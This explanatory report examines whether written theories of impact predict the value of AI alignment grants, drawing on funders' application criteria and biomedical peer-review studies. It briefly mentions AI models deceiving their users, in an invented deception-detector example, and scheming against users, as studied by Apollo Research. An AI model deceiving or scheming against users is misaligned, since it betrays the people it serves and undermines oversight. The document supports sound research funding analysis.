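# How well written theories of impact predict the value of alignment projects

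## What a theory of impact claims, and how its accuracy could be measured

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to keep people in control of those systems as they grow more capable. Researchers worry that methods that work on today's models "may not hold up tomorrow", as the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts it. AI companies do much of this research, and a small number of funders pay for most of the rest.

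The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project, which gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Some of that money comes from the companies that build the models being studied, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI. The smaller Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under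 $35 million in total between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, according to the post that introduced its successor, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

All of these funders have to choose among proposals before the work is done, and most ask applicants to explain how the work would reduce the risk.

### A chain of five links

That explanation is a theory of impact, a written account of the steps by which a project's output would lead to a valued result. Many funders and charities call this a "theory of change". *Theory of change*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides such an account into inputs, outputs, intermediate outcomes and impact, and uses malaria as an example. A charity hands out bednets, people have nets and sleep under them, fewer fall ill, and so fewer die. Researchers can count the results at each of these steps, but in alignment they can do so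 only at the early steps.

In an invented example, two researchers ask for £300,000 over eighteen months to build a deception detector, software that reads a language model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is misleading its user. Their theory of impact has five links, and the table gives the probability that each link holds, assuming all the earlier ones have held. The cautious reader's figures are a fifth lower than the central ones, and the hopeful reader's are a quarter higher.

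| Link | Cautious | Central | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector works on the models the team can test | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Leading developers learn of it | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| At least one of them puts it into use | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| It still works on much stronger models | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| It averts a serious harm that would otherwise have occurred | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
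| Product of all five | 0.0011 | 0.0034 | 0.0103 |

The central reader gives the project about one chance in 300 of averting a serious harm. The hopeful reader gives it one in 98 and the cautious reader one in 908. Each reader's estimate looks reasonable at every link, yet the hopeful and cautious readers differ more than ninefold on the value of the project. Errors of 25% in the same direction at each of five links multiply to an error of 1.25⁵, or about threefold. Errors in different directions would partly cancel, but an applicant who loves the project will tend to err in the same direction at every link.

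The same change in percentage points affects the product most when it is made to the smallest probability. Raising the first link from 0.40 to 0.50 increases the product by a quarter, while raising the last from 0.10 to 0.20 doubles it. This is a problem because the applicants know a good deal about whether they can build the detector but very little about whether some future model would have caused a disaster without it.

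A project can be worth funding even when the probabilities in its chain multiply to a small number. If the harm is large enough, a 1 in 300 chance of preventing it could be an excellent use of £300,000. Multiplying the links in one chain also leaves out other value the project might have. Even if the detector fails, the work could warn other teams off a dead end or train a researcher who does better work later.

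If a funder backed sixty projects like this one, each succeeding or failing independently, the chance that none of them would avert a harm is 82% under the central column, 54% under the hopeful column and 94% under the cautious column. A funder who saw sixty failures would therefore learn little about which reader's numbers to trust. This also assumes that someone could tell when a project had averted a harm, even though a catastrophe that did not happen can't be observed directly.

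### What funders ask applicants to write

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers have closed it, for reasons given in *Closing the LTFF*, so it has no current application form. Its old application page, EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, promised a process of less than an hour and listed "What is a Theory of Change?" among the common questions. Some of the managers continue at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* says they are most excited by applicants with "a clear theory of change" but will also fund work with a vaguer case for impact. One manager writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, colleagues may add their own scores, and the fund approves applications whose average clears a bar of roughly 2.5 to 3. The scores cover the whole application, including track record, so even a complete archive of them would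 not isolate the theory's contribution.

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. In November 2026, its *Apply for Funding* listed no general call for technical alignment research, but it did list *Project Tailwind*, a call for people who want to found AI safety organisations. The call's *Frequently Asked Questions* says founders will need to "articulate a compelling theory of change". Coefficient Giving describes this criterion most fully in its *Request for Proposals* for an AI governance call that closed in January 2026, which lists theory of change first among its criteria, ahead of track record and strategic judgment. Reviewers check whether the project has "a plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity" of a global catastrophe, and whether that strategy justifies the activities in the budget.

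Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical research, by contrast, initially asked for only 300 words. It listed 21 research areas, explained in two long passages why they mattered, and told applicants that staff might ask them to "connect your proposal to these motivations". The funder had in effect written the later links of the chain, so an applicant with a deception detector could name the relevant research area and spend the 300 words on the first link.

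Manifund, a website where projects post public proposals and donors choose among them, asks every project the same questions. Two of them, "What are this project's goals? How will you achieve them?", ask for a theory of impact without using the term. Another is "What are the most likely causes and outcomes if this project fails?" The answers from Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, include having good ideas that nobody acts on and being too slow to affect the development of advanced AI. These are weak points in its theory of impact, and Forethought probably would not have mentioned them if asked only about its goals.

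The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set five criteria for funding in 2025: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team. The actionability criterion required proposals to "outline pathways for impact", including how findings would reach the people able to use them. The fund has since closed to applications, and the Institute thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

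None of these questions and criteria requires a probability. "A plausible strategy" fairly describes the detector project in both the cautious reader's column and the hopeful reader's column.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about impact statements, the parts of an application where funders require a theory of impact, tend to conflate three questions: whether the text predicts results, whether requiring it improves selection, and whether writing it improves the project.

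A written theory of impact could predict results and still not help reviewers select projects. Perhaps capable researchers both write clear theories of impact and produce good research, in which case a reviewer who had already looked at an applicant's past papers would learn nothing more from the theory. Requiring applicants to write one may also make it less informative. Habryka (2026), who runs a funding platform that opened in 2026, observes in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants are "incentivized to pitch themselves aggressively". A theory that someone wrote to clarify their own thinking may be more informative than one they wrote to win funding.

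Writing a theory of impact might improve a project even if the theory doesn't predict the project's value. If the detector team had to describe how a developer would use their software, they might notice that it slows the model down too much for anyone to want it, and redesign it. If every applicant benefits in this way, the theories could all end up equally good, and reviewers couldn't use them to choose between projects. A funder who believed this could require applicants to write a theory without scoring it.

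The Alignment Project shows how hard it is to separate these effects afterwards. It received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor, who was an expert. The UK AI Security Institute says this helped applicants "sharpen their theory of change", as well as their plans and budgets. A panel independent of the sponsors judged the revised proposals, and 60 won funding. If those 60 projects turn out well, the cause could be the applicants' original ideas, the sponsors' advice or the panel's judgment. The panel was also scoring proposals that partly reflected the sponsors' skill.

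Experiments could separate these effects. To test selection, a funder could give two panels the same applications, with the theory of impact removed from one panel's copies, then fund some of each panel's choices and compare the results years later. To test improvement, it could randomly choose which grantees do the sharpening exercise after they have won funding. No alignment funder appears to have run either experiment.

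### Predictive validity and counterfactual value

The question about prediction has a standard measure. Predictive validity is how strongly scores given before funding go with results measured afterwards, and researchers usually express it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Measuring it takes a written score from before the work began, a measure of the result from someone who does not know that score, and a spread of projects from bad to good. Funders rarely have the last of these, because they can follow up only what they funded, and this range restriction weakens the correlation they observe. (Reviewers who state probabilities also open themselves to a check of their calibration, the match between those probabilities and how often the predicted events happen.)

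*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* explains that the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor expect most grants to yield "no or modest returns" and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. If they are right, accuracy is also harder to measure in alignment, because a correlation across sixty grants will depend heavily on where the reviewers placed one or two of them.

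A theory of impact can be right at every link and still be a poor guide to the value of a grant, because it describes the project and leaves out the other people who might have paid for it. A grant's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. If the detector team had a 60% chance of getting the same money elsewhere, the grant can be credited with only 40% of the central reader's one chance in 300, or about one in 740. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made this comparison in a set of 2026 forecasts about AI safety projects by estimating each project's chance of success at several levels of funding, including $0 from the donor in question. The researcher Abram Demski could continue his research at $0 because he already had a $100,000 transfer in place, along with other income.

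### Stand-ins for value

Evaluators cannot observe the final result, so they have to measure something that comes before it. Coefficient Giving tells would-be founders that their goal, avoiding a catastrophe, is "nearly impossible to measure". The Long-Term Future Fund told donors, in a description that Granted AI reproduces, that organisations must rely on proxies and that there is "no robust way of knowing whether succeeding on these proxy measures" makes the long-term future better.

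A study can show that reviewers predict a stand-in for value, such as citations, without showing that they predict anything a funder cares about. Suppose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3 with citations, and citations correlate at 0.3 with real value. If scores are related to value only through citations, the correlation between scores and value is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If they are also related in other ways, it could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. Even if the stand-in correlated at 0.9 with value, the range would be about −0.15 to 0.69.

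Citations measure attention from other researchers, which puts them near the second link of the detector's chain. They are easy to count and date. But another team may cite the detector paper to report that the method fails, and a company may build the detector into its monitoring without citing the paper. Much alignment work also appears as forum posts, which the usual citation indexes cover poorly.

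Adoption comes later in the chain and looks like better evidence, but it is hard to observe. FutureSearch forecast whether outside bodies would formally adopt the projects' work, and repeatedly lowered its estimates because companies and governments seldom credit outsiders in public. For example, Transluce makes tools for analysing the behaviour of AI models. FutureSearch reports that many AI companies and government institutes already use these tools privately, but the forecast required two organisations to document the use by name. Forethought had to be cited in two official documents as a basis for action, although its research already circulates widely in informal reports and its staff advise people at leading AI companies. A strict test of adoption will therefore count some useful projects as failures, while a loose test that accepts a grantee's word that a company found the work helpful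 will count some unhelpful ones as successes. Under either test, adoption doesn't show that the detector works on stronger models.

Some funders look at whether a project went on to raise more money. In 2023 three people with budgets from Manifund gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming against their users. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* estimates that Apollo raised a seed round of about $20 million in 2026, and infers a roughly tenfold return in impact. It also calls the grant less exciting than some others because other funders had already given $2 million. That discount is sensible, since Apollo might have succeeded without the grant. A bigger problem is that later funding may not reflect impact. Investors may be paying for expected revenue, and philanthropists who give later may have read much the same theory of impact as those who gave first. A persuasive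 theory can therefore win several grants, and the later ones will seem to confirm it whether or not it is true.

Expert judgment is the only proxy that can cover the whole chain, including the links nobody has yet been able to test. But Coefficient Giving describes AI safety as a field where experts "disagree on fundamental assumptions", and those disagreements affect their judgments of a project's value. Two specialists who differ on whether future models will deceive their users, for example, will value the same working deception detector differently. The experts are also often the people who chose the project. The managers of the ARM Fund count their early support for Robert Miles's AI safety videos among their better grants, and point out that the work has reached hundreds of thousands of people. They may well be right, but they were judging their own decision, and the size of the audience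 is evidence only about the second link. A fairer test of a theory of impact would use experts who had never read it, and would show them only what the project produced and who used it.

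## How well reviewers' scores of proposals predict research results

Biomedical funders have kept their reviewers' scores for decades, and researchers have compared those scores with the publications that came out of the funded projects. No alignment funder appears to have done the same, so the evidence on how well scores predict results comes almost entirely from medicine and biology.

That evidence concerns whole proposals. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) consider five criteria and then each give one overall score. The criteria are: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment (*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*). Only significance, which covers what would improve if the project met its aims, resembles a theory of impact. If overall scores predict results, that may be mostly because of what reviewers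 learned from the methods section or the applicant's past papers.

### Two readings of the same NIH grants

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha made the largest comparison in 2015, using more than 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH converts each proposal's score into a percentile, where 0 is best and 10 means that about a tenth of the proposals before that committee scored as well or better. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it, the citations to those papers, and the patents that built on them. A score one standard deviation (about ten percentile points) worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents, according to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

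Those figures compare applicants with similar records. Li and Agha adjusted for the year, the committee, and the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, career stage and institution. Without any adjustment, the fall in citations was 19%, so most of the association remains after adjusting. The committees must therefore have seen something in the proposals that a CV would not show. Li and Agha also considered whether reviewers were rewarding skill at writing proposals. If they were, adjusting for previous NIH grants should have weakened the association, but it barely changed. However, past grants are a crude measure of writing skill, and this test would miss newcomers who write persuasively.

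*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored 20 or better, where 0 is the best possible score, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09 (r² = 0.0078). Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, guessing that the one with the better score is the more cited would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Only grants that scored 2 or better clearly stood out from the rest, and Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could choose among the top 20% by lottery.

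The two sets of figures are consistent, because a sample this large can clearly show even a weak association. In the reanalysis, each percentile point of improvement in score went with about 9.6 more citations, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. A grant with a score one standard deviation better therefore averaged about 54 more citations. That is only 0.09 standard deviations of the citation counts across all the funded grants, which had a standard deviation of 574. Better scores did go with better results on average, but a funder can predict very little about how a single grant will turn out from its score.

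Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies count citations. Li and Agha modelled percentage changes, while Fang and colleagues used raw counts. The median grant had 116 citations and the mean was 291, because a few grants collected thousands. In raw counts, the gap between 3,000 and 6,000 citations matters thirty times as much as the gap between 100 and 200, so a few huge successes can dominate the analysis and hide differences among ordinary grants. In percentage terms, or logarithms, both gaps are a doubling and matter equally. *What does peer review know?*, New Things Under the Sun's review of this research, gives this difference in method as its best guess at why the two studies disagree, and prefers logarithms for data this skewed.

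The choice of scale can't explain everything, because the 54% figure depends only on whether a grant fell above or below the median, which is the same in levels and in logarithms. Fang and colleagues also could not adjust citations for the year of the award. They suspect this exaggerated the reviewers' skill, since recent grants tended to have better scores at a time when papers everywhere were collecting more citations, but it could also have hidden some of that skill.

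Logarithms are also the wrong scale for funders who count on rare great successes, as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor do. Such funders care about the total, to which the step from 3,000 to 6,000 adds thirty times as much as the step from 100 to 200. They most need to know whether reviewers can spot the rare successes. Li and Agha found that reviewers can, to some extent. Proposals with the very best scores were about twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to produce a paper among the most cited 0.1%. New Things Under the Sun describes this as unimpressive and suggests that with really accurate reviewers, the best-scored proposals might have been something like ten times as likely.

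Both analyses cover only grants that the NIH funded, nearly all of them with good scores. The US government's 2009 stimulus bill let researchers study some of the other proposals, because it included $1.7 billion that the NIH spent on projects it would normally have rejected. Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects with normally funded ones in a 2015 paper that New Things Under the Sun describes. The normally funded projects produced 13% more papers. The most cited paper from a stimulus project had 7% fewer citations than the most cited paper from a normal one, and 4% of stimulus projects produced a paper in the top 5% by citations, against 7% of normal projects. So the reviewers ranked the two groups correctly, but the gap is small given that all of the reviewers' favourites were in the normal group.

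### What range restriction hides

A study that follows up only funded proposals makes reviewers look less skilled than they are. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.4 with results among all applicants, and that the funder supports the top-scoring fifth. If the scores follow a bell curve, their spread within that fifth is only 47% of their spread among all applicants. The luck involved in doing research is as large as before. Smaller differences in score now have to show through the same amount of noise, and the correlation among funded projects falls to

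0.4 × 0.47 ÷ √(1 − 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.47²) ≈ 0.20.

The reviewers' skill has not changed, but half of the correlation has disappeared.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives a real example from pilot selection. Scores on a screening test correlated at 0.64 with success in pilot training, but among the 13% of applicants with the best scores the correlation was only 0.18. The formula for range restriction gives about 0.34, so the correlation among top scorers can be even weaker than the formula predicts.

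The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among funded ones. If the NIH had funded the top fifth strictly by score, and the relation between scores and citations were a straight line, the correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would correspond to about 0.19 among all applicants. Scores would still account for less than 4% of the variation in citations.

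The NIH does not fund strictly by score, however. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new applications from 2007 and 2008, of which the NIH funded 17%. About 15% of the funded applications were chosen ahead of others with better scores because staff at one of the NIH's institutes thought they deserved the money. Staff also negotiated changes with applicants, cutting budgets, shortening projects and addressing problems that reviewers had raised. The cuts were largest for the proposals with the worst scores. Staff could therefore have picked out a proposal with a weak score as unusually promising and then improved it, which would make the reviewers seem to have misjudged it. Alignment funders that help applicants revise their proposals, as the Alignment Project did, would face the same problem, because only scores given after the revision apply to the projects they funded.

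Lindner and Nakamura also object to using citations as the measure. Scientists often cite a paper because it helps them persuade readers, and papers with exaggerated or invalid results tend to collect more citations than sound papers with small effects. A reviewer who favoured careful, unexciting work might choose good proposals and still look like a poor judge when measured by citations. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH office that runs most of its peer review, so they had a stake in the question. Their argument undermines favourable findings as much as unfavourable ones. If citations reward exaggeration, Li and Agha may have shown only that reviewers can predict which projects will produce exaggerated results.

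In their view, a proper test would require a funder to support proposals picked at random from the whole range of scores, let the applicants carry them out unchanged, and measure whether the findings were valid as well as how much attention they got. In 2015 they knew of no such test. The test would be expensive because the funder would pay for many proposals that its reviewers thought poor. An alignment funder could run a cheaper version by setting aside a small share of its budget for proposals drawn at random from those it had rejected.

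### Other funders, and journals

Gallo and Glisson looked for every study that compared reviewers' decisions with some outside measure of research quality or impact, and found only 48. Their review, *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (2018), reports at least some predictive validity in 91% of the studies that included unfunded applicants and 71% of those that did not. Funded applicants may publish more than unfunded ones because reviewers chose well or because the grant paid for staff and equipment, so the 91% is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the effects were also small. Several studies suggested that reviewers could tell poor proposals from better ones but could not rank the best, which is the opposite of what Li and Agha found. This disagreement matters to a funder that can afford only one proposal in ten, because it has to choose among the best.

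Some of the strongest correlations in this literature come from averaging. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) studied an unnamed biomedical programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications. It grouped the grants by score and averaged each group's citations. Scores then accounted for 44% of the variation in citation impact, against less than 1% in the reanalysis of NIH grants. Averaging cancels out most of the luck of individual projects, so the 44% overstates how much scores would help a funder choose between two proposals.

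They also dropped one grant from the analysis because it had so many more citations than the rest that it could have created a false trend. That is sensible when estimating a trend, but a funder that depends on rare successes would want to know about that grant more than any other. Reviewers had given it a very good score, 1.3 on a scale where 1 is best. Across the programme, 30% of grants produced 89% of the citation impact. Gallo and Glisson returned to the same 227 grants in their review and found that a third had produced no publications, and that half of those had scored 1.9 or better. The median score of the productive grants was 1.7, so reviewers had rated many of the unproductive grants almost as highly as the productive ones.

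Journal reviewers have an easier task than proposal reviewers because they can read the finished work. New Things Under the Sun describes several studies of how well their reviews predict citations. In about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals, papers with better reviews were later cited more, even when the journal had rejected them. But three leading medical journals rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most in one sample of their submissions. Among 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review*, reviewers' opinions had no detectable relation to later citations.

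The sociology reviewers do not seem to have been trying to predict impact. They wrote mostly about their general impressions and the soundness of the argument, and only about 20% of their positive comments and 6% of their negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Reviewers' scores can therefore predict impact poorly because the reviewers were judging something else. This is one reason to ask them about impact explicitly, though they might still predict it poorly.

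### Specialists and everyone else

Most of these studies used a panel's combined score, which doesn't show which reviewers predicted well. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used individual scores. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical and life-science research, provided 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted between 2012 and 2018. Each reviewer had scored the proposals alone, before the committee met. Franzoni and colleagues sorted the scores into fifths within each funding call and followed the funded projects to the end of 2023, measuring publications, citations, citations relative to the field, and attention in the press and social media.

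Franzoni and colleagues measured a reviewer's expertise on each proposal by using a language model to compare the proposal's text with the titles and abstracts of the reviewer's papers. An endocrinologist in their data would count as a close match for a proposal on treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, a moderate match for one on colorectal cancer, and almost no match for one on the brain. The researchers called the closest quarter of matches "expert".

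They also tried to correct for range restriction by estimating how likely each proposal was to win funding and using that estimate to adjust the relation between scores and results. The method requires something that affects funding but not the research, so they used the number of proposals the reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. The correction depends on the assumption that busy reviewers did not happen to get better or worse proposals.

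Across all reviewers, scores had little or no relation to any of the four results, but the experts' scores were related to them. When an expert placed a proposal one fifth lower, it later received about 46% fewer citations. (The paper reports 63%, which is a log difference not yet converted to a percentage.) For other reviewers the difference was about 8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

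The split between experts and everyone else is somewhat oversimplified, as a finer breakdown in the paper's appendix shows. The table gives the figures from that breakdown, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| How closely the reviewer's own work matched the proposal | Fewer citations when the score was one fifth worse |
|---|---|
| Most distant quarter | No difference |
| Second quarter | 26% |
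| Third quarter | 20% |
| Closest quarter | 51% |

The reviewers in the middle appear to have had some ability to predict results, though much less than the specialists, and the figure for the third quarter is only weakly significant. The clearest practical lesson is to avoid reviewers whose work is far from the proposal. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on which proposals won, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores.

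Franzoni and colleagues then treated each score as a forecast of which fifth the project's results would fall in, and measured how far off it was. For citations, the experts' top scores missed by 2.2 fifths on average and the non-experts' by 2.0. If top scores were unrelated to results, they would also miss by 2.0 on average. The experts' lowest scores missed by only 0.8, compared with 2.1 for non-experts. Franzoni and colleagues conclude that experts are reliable when they criticise a proposal but tend to overrate the ones they praise.

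Experts can predict results and also make large errors. For example, a reviewer who rates every proposal too highly by the same amount would still put them all in the right order.

The evidence about praise and criticism is weaker than the evidence about expertise. The foundation seldom funded proposals that experts disliked, so the estimate of how accurate their criticism is rests on just 14 low scores. The way accuracy was measured also makes some of the error in praise unavoidable. About half the scores given to funded projects were top scores, but only a fifth of the projects could finish in the top fifth, so at least three in five of the top scores had to be wrong. This affects experts and non-experts alike, so the evidence that experts overpraise is the gap of about 0.2 between the two groups.

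Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may overrate the importance of their own area, favour ideas that fit their existing beliefs, or deliberately direct money to their field. They found no sign that experts were taking a chance on unusually novel proposals. Each of their suggested explanations is plausible in alignment, where an interpretability specialist, for example, may have built a career on the approach that a proposal would advance. One safeguard would be to give a specialist's objections more weight than their enthusiasm, though 14 scores are weak evidence for such a rule.

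The foundation did not assign reviewers at random. Its staff may have found specialists most easily for mainstream proposals, whose results are also easier to predict. Franzoni and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing scores given by the same reviewer, but this did not remove it. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni 2025) registers a randomised trial that could remove it. Each reviewer is randomly assigned to predict the results of a biomedical project that is either close to their own work or distant from it, and the plan called for at least 490 predictions. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj 2026) gives mid-March 2026 as the trial's expected end date, but no results appear to be public yet. The survey *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reports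 that researchers have rarely run such experiments on scientific evaluation.

Other evidence on expertise is mixed. According to the American Economic Association, a later study by Li looked at NIH committees on which a member had cited the applicant's work, a sign that the two did closely related research. Those better-informed reviewers were at least slightly better at predicting which projects would earn more citations. In social science, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) collected forecasts of the results of 100 research projects and found that expertise in the field did not improve accuracy. The average forecast was quite good, but more confident forecasters were less accurate.

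The difference may be due to the task. An educated outsider can follow the description of a social experiment and guess what people will do, whereas a proposal in cell biology is hard even to understand without training. A theory of impact for an alignment project involves both kinds of judgment. For the deception detector from the first section, a specialist in interpretability is probably the best judge of whether the software will work on today's models. But whether a developer will adopt it depends on that company's costs and priorities, which the specialist's papers don't qualify them to predict. A single overall score would mix a well-informed judgment with a guess, so a funder could ask different people to score the early and late links separately.

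### Disagreement between reviewers

When reviewers disagree about a proposal, they cannot all be predicting its results well. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It reports reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from which reviewers a proposal happened to get and other chance factors. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Averaging each proposal's reviews, usually three to five of them, raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers commonly ask for 0.75, which would take 8 reviewers per proposal at the Norwegian Cancer Society and 14 at the Foundation Dam.

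Reliability limits how well scores can predict results, because a score cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. This limit is between 0.42 and 0.54 for a single Norwegian review, and between 0.71 and 0.81 for the averaged scores. Real predictions fall well below the limit. Suppose that the average score from an unlimited number of reviewers would correlate at 0.4 with a project's results. Scores from a panel with a reliability of 0.5 would then correlate at 0.4 × 0.71, or 0.28. If the funder supported only the top-scoring fifth of proposals, the correlation among the funded projects would be about 0.14. Findings as weak as those from the NIH could therefore occur even if reviewers, as a group, know a fair amount.

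Adding reviewers would improve predictions, but choosing reviewers who agree more might not. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the fixed habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder would gain little by removing the people who always disagree with their colleagues. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Together with the results from Novo Nordisk, this suggests that some disagreement is useful. Two specialists may each notice something that the other missed, and the average of their scores reflects both observations. Training reviewers to agree could therefore make their scores more consistent but less accurate as predictions.

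Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding in 81% to 82% of cases for the weaker applications, but in only 33% to 35% for those with the best scores. The reviewers' level of expertise made no difference to how often they agreed.

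High agreement doesn't always mean reviewers can tell proposals apart. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union fellowship programme, reports very high agreement among reviewers and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. If nearly every proposal scores around 90 out of 100, the reviewers agree closely, but their scores give the funder little basis for choosing between proposals.

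Machine-learning researchers, who do much of the work in alignment, have also tested their own reviewers. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees, and both times the committees disagreed about many of the papers that at least one of them wanted to accept. These reviewers were judging finished papers, so unlike reviewers of proposals, they did not have to guess whether the work would succeed.

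If the managers of the ARM Fund agreed with each other about as well as the Norwegian reviewers did, the average of three independent scores would have a reliability between 0.40 and 0.55. The reliability would be lower if some managers read a colleague's assessment before giving their own score, because they would tend to repeat any mistakes in it. With scores this noisy, many applications near the fund's bar would get the opposite decision from a different group of three managers.

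### What a test on alignment grants would need

Biomedical results may not transfer well to alignment. Most reviewers in these studies judged established kinds of research, using methods that had worked before, and citations were at least available as a measure of success. Alignment reviewers often judge new methods for models that don't exist yet, which should make prediction harder. But alignment funders receive proposals from students and career changers as well as professors. That variety would make weak proposals easier to spot, and the studies Gallo and Glisson surveyed suggest that reviewers spot weak proposals fairly well.

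An alignment funder could test how well its reviewers' scores predict results by repeating Li and Agha's comparison on its own grants, but most funders have made too few. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or about 7.5%. If its panel had chosen strictly by score, and scores correlated at 0.4 with results among all applicants, the correlation among the winners would be about 0.17 because their scores would span a narrower range. The fund would need about 270 completed projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants before it closed, which would be enough if its managers' scores still exist and someone who had not seen them could grade nine years of results by a consistent standard.

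## How often the impacts described in proposals come about

A researcher can check the claims in an impact statement one by one, whereas a reviewer's score covers the whole proposal. If the deception detector team wrote that AI developers would use its software, a researcher could find out five years later whether any of them did. Few researchers have checked impact statements this way for any kind of research, and nobody appears to have done so across an alignment funder's grants.

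The existing comparisons of proposals with results measure different things, so their findings can both be true even though they seem to conflict. UK researchers started with the impacts that universities reported and found that applicants had predicted most of them. US researchers started with the benefits that scientists had promised and found that the scientists later reported fewer.

### Successes traced back to their proposals

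The UK reviews research at its universities every five or six years through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps decide how much block funding each university gets. Since 2014, universities have also had to submit impact case studies, which describe in four or five pages what their research contributed to society. They submitted 6,975 in the 2014 round, according to *Understanding the funding characteristics of research impact* (Reddick, Malkov and colleagues, 2022). Nearly all describe successes, since a university has no reason to submit research that nobody used.

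In *How unpredictable is research impact?*, Yaqub, Malkov and Siepel (2023) traced case studies back to the grant applications behind them, assembling 2,194 pairs. For all of them, they compared the impact's topic with the funder's remit. For 209 pairs, they also compared the impact the applicants predicted with the impact the university later claimed, and the two aligned in 76% of cases. The UK's research councils dropped separate impact statements in 2020, so all of these applications predate that change.

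The comparison covered the topic of the impact and the stakeholders, meaning the people and organisations the research would affect. *How unpredictable is research impact?*, Research Impact Canada's summary for people who help researchers find users for their work, reports that topics matched at least partly in 84% of pairs and stakeholders in 88%. At least 72% of pairs must therefore have matched at least partly on both, and the overall figure of 76% may be the share that did. The strictest kind of match was "exact topic identification", in which the technology or other output named in the application later appeared in the case study.

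An application and a case study can partly match even when the application's prediction failed. Suppose the detector team predicted that AI companies would use its software to monitor their models. The software doesn't work, but one company uses the team's test data to evaluate its own detector. A generous reader would find the two accounts aligned because both involve AI companies and deception by language models, even though the detector failed at the first step. Some alignment is also almost guaranteed, since any impact of a study of asthma treatment will probably concern asthma. Comparing each application with a different project's case study from the same field would show how much of the 76% comes from the topic alone.

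In just over half of the pairs, the researchers had worked with the people who would use the results (co-production). Predictions matched outcomes more closely in these projects, according to the 2022 preprint by Yaqub and colleagues. Working with users may make them more likely to adopt the results, or users may agree to take part only when they can already see what they would do with the work. In either case, an applicant with a committed partner knows much more about who will use the research than an applicant without one.

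The way the researchers classified the projects could also explain part of the association. In a passage that Research Impact Canada quotes, they expected to find evidence of co-production in either the application or the later case study. If both documents named the same partner, their stakeholders would match almost automatically. If only the case study named a partner, a funder could not have learned about it from the application.

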